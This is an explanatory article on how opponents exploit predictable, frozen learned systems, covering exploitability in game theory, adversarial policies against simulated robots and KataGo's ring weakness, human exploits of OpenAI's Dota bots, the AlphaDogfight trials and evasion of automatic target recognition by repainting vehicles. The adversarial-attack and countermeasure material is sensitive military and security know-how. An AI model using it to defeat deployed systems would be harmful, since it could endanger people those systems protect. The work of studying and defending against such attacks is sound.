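# How opponents exploit predictable learned systems and defeat automated recognition

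## What makes a learned system exploitable

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from data or practice rather than from rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Examples include programs that play Go, fly simulated fighters or pick out vehicles in radar images. Once such a system is in use, people who want it to fail can sometimes watch what it does. If it responds to the same situation in the same way every time, they can learn to predict its response and prepare a counter, and they have as long as the system stays in service to do so.

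How much an opponent gains by studying a predictable system depends on the contest. Some systems lose to anyone who has watched them for an afternoon, while others would lose nothing even if opponents knew every move in advance. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to measure this difference for systems that choose actions. Analysing systems that recognise objects requires a few more terms.

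### Why a fielded system repeats itself

In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) divides a model's life into training and deployment. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The deployed model then uses these parameters to handle new inputs.

A system can in principle keep learning while it is in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, notes that such a system is difficult to test, since a result describes only the version tested. The study instead describes a loop in which developers train a model, field it, monitor it, and retrain it when its performance drifts. The retrained model counts as a new version, which they must evaluate and field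 again. Between versions the system is frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change while it is in use.

A frozen system can still act at random with fixed probabilities, but developers often remove the randomness as well. Random variation during training lets a system discover actions it would otherwise miss. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) describes "switching off the noise" after training as common practice. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) explains that real applications often demand reliability, safety and traceability. Regular behavior makes it easier for an inspector to reconstruct a system's actions, but it also makes them easier for an opponent to predict.

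Freezing a system also makes it easier for an opponent to learn to beat it. When two players learn at the same time, each has to adapt to the other's changing behaviour. If one player's behaviour is fixed, the game becomes a single-player problem for the other. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this to search for a winning strategy with ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward).

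### Policy, best response and exploitability

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to every available action, given everything the system has observed. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. A system with a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against one particular fixed policy, but it need not be good play in general. The game's value is the average payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent by playing optimally. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games, written as a table of strategies and payoffs, have a solution of this type. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the most that one player can guarantee equals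 the least to which the other can hold that player.

Exploitability is the gap between that guarantee and what a given policy earns against its worst opponent. Write π for the policy, V for the game's value to the player using it, BR(π) for the opponent's best response, and u for the average payoff to the policy. Then:

exploitability(π) = V − u(π, BR(π))

Exploitability is never negative, and when it is zero, an opponent gains nothing from knowing the policy perfectly. Timbers and colleagues define it as the average of this gap over both players, whereas *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) assigns a figure to each player's strategy separately. The single-player version is the useful one for a defender with one system in the field.

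### A drone that favours one side

Suppose a drone must break left or right as an interceptor closes in, and the interceptor must commit to a side before seeing which way the drone goes. A correct guess gives the interceptor +1 and the drone −1, and a wrong guess reverses the signs. The drone's policy is a single number, q, the probability that it breaks left.

An interceptor that always goes left wins with probability q and loses with probability 1 − q, so it earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. One that always goes right earns 1 − 2q. The best response earns the larger of the two, which is |2q − 1|, so the drone earns −|2q − 1| against it.

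The game's value is 0. If either the drone or the interceptor chooses each direction half the time, the average payoff is zero whatever the other does, so neither side can guarantee itself more. The formula then gives an exploitability of 0 − (−|2q − 1|) = |2q − 1|.

| Chance of breaking left (q) | Correct guesses per 100 by the best response | Exploitability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
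| 0.6 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |

The interceptor's crew can collect most of this without access to the drone's software. At q = 0.7, a crew that logs eleven evasions and then bets on the more common side will have picked the side the drone favours about 92 per cent of the time. If they have, the drone loses an average of 0.4 per encounter from then on, until somebody changes q.

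Randomising evenly also has a drawback, because it does not exploit a predictable opponent. The drone at q = 0.5 averages zero even against an interceptor that always goes left, which it could beat every time by breaking right. Timbers and colleagues note the same of rock-paper-scissors, where random play only ties on average with a player who always chooses rock. A best response does exploit the opponent, but it can be exploitable itself. "Always go left" is the best response to q = 0.7 and has an exploitability of 1, so an interceptor that settles on it will lose every time if the drone's operators notice and always break right. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) guard against a related problem in developing game-playing programs, which is that candidates that face only static opponents may become fitted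 to those opponents' peculiar flaws.

Something close to this game has appeared over Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs begin to maneuver away from threats*, from October 2024, describes a Russian ZALA reconnaissance drone that dropped to one side as a Ukrainian interceptor approached and repeated the same manoeuvres, which suggested a pre-programmed routine. Militarnyi's *Russians Modify UAVs to Protect Against Ukrainian Interceptor Drones* reported in March 2025 that wreckage contained an extra camera for triggering the evasion. Serhii Flash, the radio specialist who disclosed the find, suggested that interceptors should eventually carry software that accounts for the target's likely manoeuvres, which would be at least an attempt at a best response.

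The parallel is loose, because engineers apparently programmed these evasions and neither account measures how often the drones turned each way. A real chase also involves more than one guess. Flash thought the Russian developers were counting on repeated sharp turns to drain the interceptor's battery. Still, the model shows why a fixed routine becomes riskier as more drones use it. Militarnyi's *Russians Have Begun to Serially Equip Supercam Drones With Interceptor Evasion Systems* reported that by September 2025 most Supercams, another type of Russian drone, had factory-made detectors that trigger an evasion automatically. If many aircraft share one routine, a crew that learns it from the first can use it against the rest.

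### What ordinary results conceal

Win rates are a poor guide to exploitability, because most opponents do not play the best response. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a small version of poker, and matched it against a near-optimal player. The near-optimal player won, but took only 30 per cent of what a best response could have taken. When each faced its own best response, the trained agent lost slightly more than a player choosing actions uniformly at random.

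Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games. An exact best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible play, and two-player no-limit poker has around 10^160 decision points. Researchers instead train an opponent against the system and measure how much it wins. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NashPG* that this gives only a lower bound, since a better-trained opponent might win more. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess agent, their learned opponent beat an early version but not the later ones, and the researchers suspected that it had never chanced on a first win to learn from.

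Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess player with one beatable line and a player who resigns every game have the same exploitability, because each loses to its best response. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the exploit. This is arguably the more practical measure for a fielded system, because it relates to how long the system will last.

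### When predictability does no harm

The drone loses because it repeats a choice that it needed to hide. Randomising the choice fixes this. Further training to find the "correct" side would not help, because there isn't one.

Go is different because the players move in turn, both see the whole board, and chance plays no part. In any finite game of this kind, one can in principle work backwards from the final positions, marking each as won, lost or drawn, and then give every earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. Following these marks gives a player an optimal policy with no randomness. An opponent who knows the whole policy can still do no better than the game's value. Noughts and crosses is small enough to check by hand, and a perfect program that always makes the same replies will always draw with a perfect opponent. The drone could not play this way because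 the interceptor had to commit without seeing the drone's choice. If the interceptor could wait and follow the turn, randomising would gain the drone nothing.

When a deterministic Go program loses repeatedly to the same trick, it loses because its moves are bad, not because it repeats them. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and then trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent learned to steer the game towards nearly full boards that the network misjudged. The network rated such a position a certain win and the program passed, which ended the game in a loss. In one instance, a longer search lowered the estimated chance of winning to 0.23, close to the truth, but the program had by then put so much of its search into passing that it passed anyway.

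This exploit depended on how computer Go environments count stones at the end of a game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. But under the rules in force, AlphaZero misjudged the position, and it did so each time the opponent recreated it. The remedy is to evaluate those boards better, as it would be for the blind spot that attackers later found in KataGo, a much stronger program. Adding randomness might make the trap harder to set up, but it would lead to some worse moves elsewhere and leave the misjudgement in place.

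Li and colleagues note that AlphaZero-style search excels in games without hidden information or chance, but cannot minimise exploitability in games such as poker, where players hold private cards and must sometimes bluff.

### Automatic target recognition

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and classifies military objects in data from sensors such as cameras, thermal imagers and radars. A detection step marks places that seem to contain something other than background, and a classification step gives each candidate a label, such as "truck" or "tank". The software may then pass the label to an analyst, ask an operator to approve a strike, or trigger an action with no further human decision. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026), a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, insists that a human always authorises drone strikes, even where AI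 helps with parts of the process. The same article describes a reported attack mode of the US-made Hornet drone in which an operator selects an object, possibly one that AI has flagged, and the drone carries out the rest of the attack.

Recognition depends on an object's signature, the features in a given sensor's data that allow a person or system to recognise it. A truck has a different signature for each type of sensor. A camera records its colour and outline, a thermal imager detects its warm engine, and a radar measures the pattern of its reflections. Fresh paint may transform the truck's camera signature while barely affecting its radar signature.

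Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that developers supply a very large number of labelled images, from which the algorithm learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. Developers do not usually specify these features by hand. For Russian vehicles, forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol would be obvious cues. Some of the resulting narrowness is deliberate. De Cubber said that nobody who trains a recogniser on military buses wants it to label school buses the same way. But if a recogniser relies on a stable signature, an opponent can try to evade it by changing that signature.

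A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a system fail, such as applying new paint, using a decoy or changing tactics. The term "adversarial example" is narrower and means an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learned model gets it wrong. NIST's definition also requires the altered input to remain similar to the original by some measure. The stripes that Russian crews have painted on trucks would hardly meet that requirement. They may work by making the truck out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

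How well an opponent can aim a countermeasure depends on how much they know about the system. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, and black-box when the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. An army facing a recogniser in the field may not be able to do even that, and may have to infer what the software responds to from which vehicles get hit.

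A recogniser that relies on an outdated signature needs examples of the target's new appearance, because neither randomness nor deeper search will correct it. A repainted truck is still a truck, so varying the labels at random would only cause more mistakes, and the recogniser cannot work out the right label from fixed rules the way a Go program can, in principle, evaluate a position. The National Academies point out that using new examples requires having equipment in place to collect and organise them, followed by retraining and a fresh evaluation. Even then, the recogniser can become outdated again if the opponent repaints the truck, whereas a corrected judgement about a Go position stays correct because the rules don't change.

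## How opponents learn to beat a fixed policy

A crew facing the drone that breaks left 70 per cent of the time only has to count how often it breaks each way. After eleven sightings, the crew can identify the favoured side about 92 per cent of the time, because the count is wrong only if the drone has broken left five times or fewer. A stronger habit takes fewer sightings to detect. If the drone breaks left nine times in ten, the crew will be right 97 per cent of the time after three sightings. If it breaks left six times in ten, the crew will be right only 75 per cent of the time after eleven sightings, and needs about fifty to reach 92 per cent.

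The crew observes the drone, builds a model of its behavior (here a single estimated number) and uses the model to choose a response. The crew then has to keep watching in case the drone's operators change the routine.

Tallying a drone's choices becomes impractical when they depend on many features of the situation. Suppose the choice varies with ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the interceptor is above the drone or whether the drone's battery is low. That makes 1,024 situations, and seeing each one eleven times would take more than 11,000 encounters. A Go program or a simulated robot responds to far more than ten features. Attackers therefore use a second learning program, which plays against the target system until it finds a way to win.

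### Training an adversarial policy

An adversarial policy is a policy trained to beat one particular victim, whether or not it plays well in general. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, produced such policies with ordinary reinforcement learning. Like Timbers and colleagues, they held the victim fixed, which made it part of the attacker's environment, like gravity or the floor. Suppose the game is in state s and the attacker takes action a. The next state, s′, also depends on the victim's action, b, but the victim's frozen policy π gives every b a set probability. The chance of reaching s′ is therefore:

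P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The attacker learns from the games it plays, so it does not need to be given π or compute this sum. Gleave and colleagues rewarded the attacker for a win and penalised it for a loss or a draw. They gave no reward for standing, running or blocking, so training could produce any behaviour that won.

This was a black-box attack, in which the attacker could play the victim as often as it liked and see its actions.

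The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which programs improve by playing copies or earlier versions of one another. This took between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many, and one attacker took about eight hours to train on four processor cores. Finding good training settings took further runs.

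In a game called *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. A normally trained blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, while an adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 per cent without standing up. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. An adversarial goalkeeper in a penalty shoot-out also won from the ground.

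In sumo, falling over loses the game at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normally trained opponents did. The attack also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because a four-legged body gives the attacker fewer joint positions with which to influence the victim (15 instead of 24), but it also differs from the other body in other ways.

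In most of the games, the attacker won by finding particular postures that disrupted the victim's play, not just by being unfamiliar. The researchers checked this by testing opponents that moved at random or did not move. These won less than 1 per cent of matches in sumo and *You Shall Not Pass*, though they won 30 to 50 per cent in the shoot-out.

A further test hid the opponent from the victim by replacing the opponent's position in the victim's input with a constant. Against a normal blocker, blinding the runner raised the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent. Against the adversarial blocker, however, the blinded runner won 99 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker had been winning by changing what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. Its body in effect served as an adversarial example, much as altered pixels do in an image.

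Gleave and colleagues modelled the victims, including the runner, as choosing their actions with some randomness, but the victims still lost. Randomness does not correct a bad response, as with the boards that AlphaZero misjudged.

Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner by continuing its training against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. One trained against both did better, although the normal blocker now beat it in 57 per cent of games, up from 48. When the researchers repeated the attack on the repaired runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, now by lying down where the runner would trip over them. The researchers saw some promise in this because the repair seemed to have forced the attacker to make physical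 contact, but they had tested only one round of repair, in one game.

### Attackers who imitate the victim

The attackers in these experiments never built an explicit model of the victim. They learned which of their own actions won, but little about how the victim would behave in positions they had not tried. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) added a separate network, the imitator, which learns to copy the victim from records of its play. Another network learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the victim's, and the imitator trains to make them harder to tell apart. At each step, the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the attacker receives this prediction as an extra input. The attacker and imitator train together because the attacker's changing behaviour keeps leading the victim into new situations for the imitator to learn from.

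Bui and colleagues tested this on the same simulated robots. Their attack builds on a method by Guo and colleagues, which rewards the attacker for its own gains and for the victim's losses, so the difference between the last two columns is the fairest measure of what the imitator adds.

| Game | Normally trained opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | With an imitator added |
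|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shoot-out | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo, humanoid | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo, four-legged | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The figures are shares of games won, for the stronger of Bui and colleagues' two versions of the imitator. This version doubled the win rate in humanoid sumo, helped somewhat in the shoot-out and made almost no difference elsewhere. In four-legged sumo, the newer attackers mostly learned to force draws. Win rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Gleave and colleagues reported 86 per cent at *You Shall Not Pass* from the best of five training runs, but their method reached only 56 per cent when Bui and colleagues ran it.

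In humanoid sumo, the imitator's benefit was clearest when the researchers hid the victim from the attacker. The attacker with an imitator could rely largely on prediction instead of sight and still won 66 per cent of games, while the win rate of the attacker trained by Guo and colleagues' method fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent.

Imitation matters outside the laboratory because an opponent may have recordings of a system but no chance to play against it thousands of times. Bui and colleagues did not test that case, since their attacker played against the real victim throughout. A copy made only from recordings would be least reliable in situations the recordings do not contain, which is where a hidden weakness is likely to be.

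A model of the victim can also go out of date when the victim changes, but Bui and colleagues prove a limit on how much a small change can protect the victim. The most that an attacker can earn from the new victim differs from what it could earn from the old one by at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the largest difference between the old and new policies in any situation. A slight adjustment therefore cannot remove a large weakness, although the attacker may have to train again to exploit it. However, the constant contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ sets how much later rewards count, and this factor is 10,000 at Gleave and colleagues' setting of γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the victim has barely changed.

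### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were the best of their kind but not superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a much harder target, KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The amount of search is counted in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

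The attacker also combined a network with a search. A normal Go program searches as if its opponent would choose moves much as it would itself, but the attacker played nothing like KataGo. Whenever the attacker's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it therefore used KataGo's own network to predict the move. Timbers and colleagues had used the same method against their copy of AlphaZero. An attacker that can run its opponent's network doesn't need an imitation of it.

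The method needs more access than the attack on the robots did. The attacker can submit any position to the victim's network and read the output, but cannot see the parameters. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this level of access.

The standard attack modeled KataGo as playing straight from its network, without searching, because simulating the full search would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used. This simplification did little to weaken the attack.

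An untrained network loses nearly every game to KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues first trained their attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo, which its developers had published, and moved it on to stronger versions as its win rate rose. They then gradually increased how much KataGo searched before each move. The attacker could also learn from lost games, because its training included side tasks such as predicting which player would own each point on the board at the end.

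The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, using a version of the passing trick that had worked on AlphaZero. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained a new attacker against the patched version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. This attacker played quite differently and won by capturing ring-shaped groups of stones.

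| KataGo's search per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82 and 72 per cent of games at the two highest settings. With only fifty games at each, the difference between those two rates could be chance, but the fall from 97 per cent is too large for that. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The attacker used 600 visits throughout and did no better with more.

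### How the ring attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures and removes from the board by occupying the last empty point next to it. A surrounded group can survive if it encloses two separate empty spaces, since the opponent cannot fill both at once. Otherwise it must break out or capture some of the stones around it.

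The attacker begins by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of its own stones. The attacker then builds a second wall around this ring, often with moves that KataGo does not answer because it is already strong in that area. This traps the ring between the attacker's stones inside and outside. The attacker fills the remaining empty points and captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

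*Game analysis*, a commentary on the project's website, follows one such game with the help of Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the research team. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent. The attacker began its sacrificial group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Up to move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that Pelrine thought someone who had played for a few months might find. After that, it could not save the ring. In another game, KataGo's estimate of its chances jumped between more than 99 per cent and less than 1 per cent several times in the 25 moves before the capture.

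David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this type have trouble judging groups that form a closed loop. Such groups are rare in normal games, so self-play would have produced few examples to learn from. Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, with the loop closed in one and open in the other, and found that the difference in the network's activity was concentrated in a few channels of one late layer.

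If the network misevaluates the ring, a deeper search will keep relying on the same error until it reaches the capture. The researchers took positions from five lost games and gave KataGo a billion search visits in each, but it still did not find the right move.

### Other programs and human imitators

The attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, as shown on the project's *Human games* page. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker, so no single ranking by strength fits these results. The attacker was at some disadvantage against Wang because it was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of his, but the researchers doubt that it would have won with a better model of him.

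Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low but surprising for a program that loses to a novice and was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent.

Pelrine studied records of the attacker's games and then played without computer assistance. Against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest available on a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would expect to beat anyone. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits he won six of nine games, while the attacking program had won only 6.1 per cent. This is most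 likely because the program had fitted its moves to KataGo's replies, whereas Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it. Other players have since used the ring attack on several more programs.

Finding the attack took a copy of KataGo and thousands of days of computing on a graphics processor, but a player then needed only some game records and an ordinary account on a Go server to use it. An attacker who can run one program freely might therefore find a weakness and pass it on to people who have never had access to the real target. The evidence comes from Go programs trained in broadly similar ways, so it does not show that a weakness would carry over to a system built on other principles.

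KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had practised against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring weakness. KataGo's developers later trained it on such positions, which weakened the original attack but did not end attacks of this kind.

### Players against OpenAI's Dota 2 programs

People can also find weaknesses without the help of a training program, and two early public trials of this used the video game *Dota 2*. In the full game, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other team's main building, called the Ancient. In August 2017, after its program for a one-against-one version had beaten several top professionals, OpenAI let visitors to a tournament try to beat the program by any means they could think of. They played over 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*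 (2017) describes three types of exploit that worked. In one, the player repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers that accompany each side into a chase around the map, until the program's defensive tower fell. In another, the player used two cheap items to gain a large speed advantage at the start.

OpenAI fixed at least one weakness of this kind within days. A professional player called Pajkatt had beaten an earlier version by buying an unusual item early, and the company added that purchase to the options used in training. It expected the same approach to fix the new exploits.

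In April 2019, OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for five-against-five Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI opened the program to the public for a few days that month in an event called Arena. It said it did so partly because its one-against-one program had been exploitable and it did not know whether the new one was. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and that 29 of these teams won a total of 42.

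People won 0.6 per cent of the games, but OpenAI counted the 3,140 abandoned games as wins for its program. Some teams left before play started, after an unfavourable selection of heroes. People won 1.0 per cent of the 4,117 games that teams played to the end. They would probably have won a smaller share if every game had been finished, since teams that left early were mostly losing.

The average team played little more than two games, hardly enough to observe an opponent, let alone test a plan against it, but a few persisted. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that the first human win came after 459 games and just over six hours, and that one team won ten games. According to ONE Esports, those ten wins came in a row and followed a consistent plan. The team's players avoided large battles with the program, spread out, attacked undefended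 buildings, and escaped using invisibility, which the program handled badly. They also bought items that did extra damage to buildings so that they could destroy the Ancient quickly once they had exposed it.

A run like that is very unlikely to be luck, since even a team with a 50 per cent chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The plan also suited this opponent, which OpenAI described as relying heavily on large group battles. In training, the program had played 80 per cent of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions, and these opponents may seldom have avoided a fight for long. Only one team is on record as winning this way so often, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from the plan and how much from the players' skill.

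Players shared the weaknesses they found on Reddit and Discord. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. The ten wins are compatible with this, since the winning plan took five coordinated players. But a search lasting a few days is a weak test, given that the ring weakness in KataGo went unnoticed for years. OpenAI also does not make clear whether the public version of OpenAI Five was frozen during the event, and it dates the training run to 22 April, the day after Arena closed.

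### A pilot against a simulated fighter

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 matched a human pilot against a program that could not adapt. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invited eight teams to build programs that would fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a range of practice opponents. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, and the most advanced had learned by playing frozen copies of its earlier versions. The teams' programs competed against one another in August 2020, and the winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. He wore a virtual-reality headset meant to show him the same information the program received.

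Heron's program had an obvious habit of turning straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, firing head-on and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training may not normally face off like this or come within 500 feet of each other. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the program had 213 kills and 16 deaths against other programs, and Banger had watched its earlier fights. He avoided a quick death by countering the head-on attack with evasive manoeuvres, but he lost all five rounds without firing a shot.

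Defense One's *An AI Just Beat a Human F-16 Pilot In a Dogfight — Again* reports that the rules barred the programs from learning during the trials, which an engineer at Heron called "a little bit unfair". By the fifth round Banger had changed his tactics considerably and was lasting much longer, but according to Defense One he had not learned fast enough.

That may be right, but five rounds are too few to establish it. Banger was also getting used to the headset and controls, which might have helped him survive longer against any opponent. No second pilot flew the same fights without first watching the program, so it is unclear how much the preparation helped. Surviving longer also does not necessarily bring a pilot closer to winning, because he can learn to dodge an attack without ever getting into a position to shoot.

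The result shows that an opponent may recognise a habit and still be unable to punish it. Heron's program aimed so well that the competition's commentators credited it with "superhuman aiming ability", according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. If the head-on attack works even against someone who expects it, repeating it carries little risk. But the match does not show that the program was hard to exploit. It had lost 16 times to other programs, and Banger had only five attempts, whereas the simulated-robot attackers had trained for 20 million time steps. A learning program trained against a frozen copy of Heron's would have been a much harder test.

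Lee Ritholtz of Lockheed Martin, whose team came second, told Defense One that he would train a program, deploy it, bring back the data, then retrain and redeploy it. Under that plan, the program might improve between fights, but only its human opponent could adapt during one.

Since then, AI has moved from simulators into real fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a converted F-16 in flight tests in Florida. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights, using data from a real infrared sensor. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that by September 2026 AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range. These are advances in flying the aircraft and using its sensors. The number of successful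 intercepts does not measure how well an agent would do against a pilot who had flown against it the day before and had time to think about that flight. Test pilots may well have tried this, but air forces have good reason to keep the results secret.

### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compares how two card-playing agents of similar strength hold up against a trained attacker. They play *Legends of Code and Magic*, a game designed for AI competitions in which each player draws from a deck of 30 cards and hides their hand. The leading program, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network and no search. Rubin built a rival that searches by sampling hands and decks the opponent might hold, working out how its possible turns would fare against each, and picking the turn with the best average. Game theorists call this kind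 of search unsound because it evaluates each sampled hand as if the cards were face up, and so can miss the value of hiding information. One might expect this to make the agent easy to exploit.

Rubin's agent and ByteRL were close in direct play. One version of Rubin's agent won 50.5 per cent of its games against ByteRL, and another won 51.35 per cent of 10,000 games under the competition's official referee and time limit.

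Rubin then trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each agent, following a method that Haluška and Schmid had published for beating ByteRL. The attacker's win rate settled at 90.1 per cent against ByteRL and at 61.9 per cent against the searching agent when that agent sampled 16 possible hands. As with the poker agents that Timbers and colleagues tested, the score in an ordinary match was a poor guide to how much a dedicated opponent could win.

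The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, because Rubin trained only one attacker against each agent, and a second run might have produced a different result. When the agent sampled 64 hands instead of 16, the attacker's win rate rose to 69.3 per cent. More sampling may have made the agent easier to exploit, or the increase may be due to chance variation between training runs.

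The searching agent also differed slightly between the two comparisons. During the attacks it knew which cards were in its opponent's deck, and in direct play that knowledge made it stronger. It did not have that knowledge when it won 50.5 per cent against ByteRL. Nobody has attacked the version that played the 10,000 official games, and Rubin expects it to be more exploitable than the ones he tested. The attack may also work better against ByteRL, since Haluška and Schmid developed it to target ByteRL. An attacker designed to exploit the weaknesses of sampled search might win more than 61.9 per cent.

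## Randomised play, varied training opponents and repair

ByteRL lost 90 per cent of its games to a trained attacker. The developer of such a program can randomise its choices, train it against more varied opponents, or repair weaknesses as they are found. Randomising helps only with choices that need to stay hidden, such as whether the drone turns left or right, so a Go program that misjudges a ring of stones needs one of the other two remedies.

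### Randomising with the right odds

The drone's two directions were equally good, so choosing each half the time was safest. When the options differ in value, the odds of choosing them must differ too. Suppose one patrol must guard two airport terminals. A successful attack does 3 units of damage at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and an attack on a guarded terminal fails. An attacker who has watched for months knows how often the patrol visits each terminal, but not where it will be today.

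If the patrol guards A with probability p, an attack on A costs the defenders 3(1 − p) on average, and an attack on B costs p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defenders do best by making the two equal:

3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.75

The expected loss is then 0.75 at either terminal. Guarding A every day would raise it to 1, because the attacker would go to B. Tossing a coin each morning would be worse than not randomising at all, with an expected loss of 1.5, because the attacker would go to A and find it unguarded half the time.

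The defenders' equilibrium mixed strategy is to guard A three days in four, at random. No attacker can then do more than 0.75 of expected damage, however long they have watched. But this guarantee holds only if the damage values used to calculate the strategy are right. If an attack on B would actually do 2 of damage, the attacker would choose B and the expected loss would be 1.5. Using the correct probability for that case, p = 0.6, would have limited the expected loss to 1.2.

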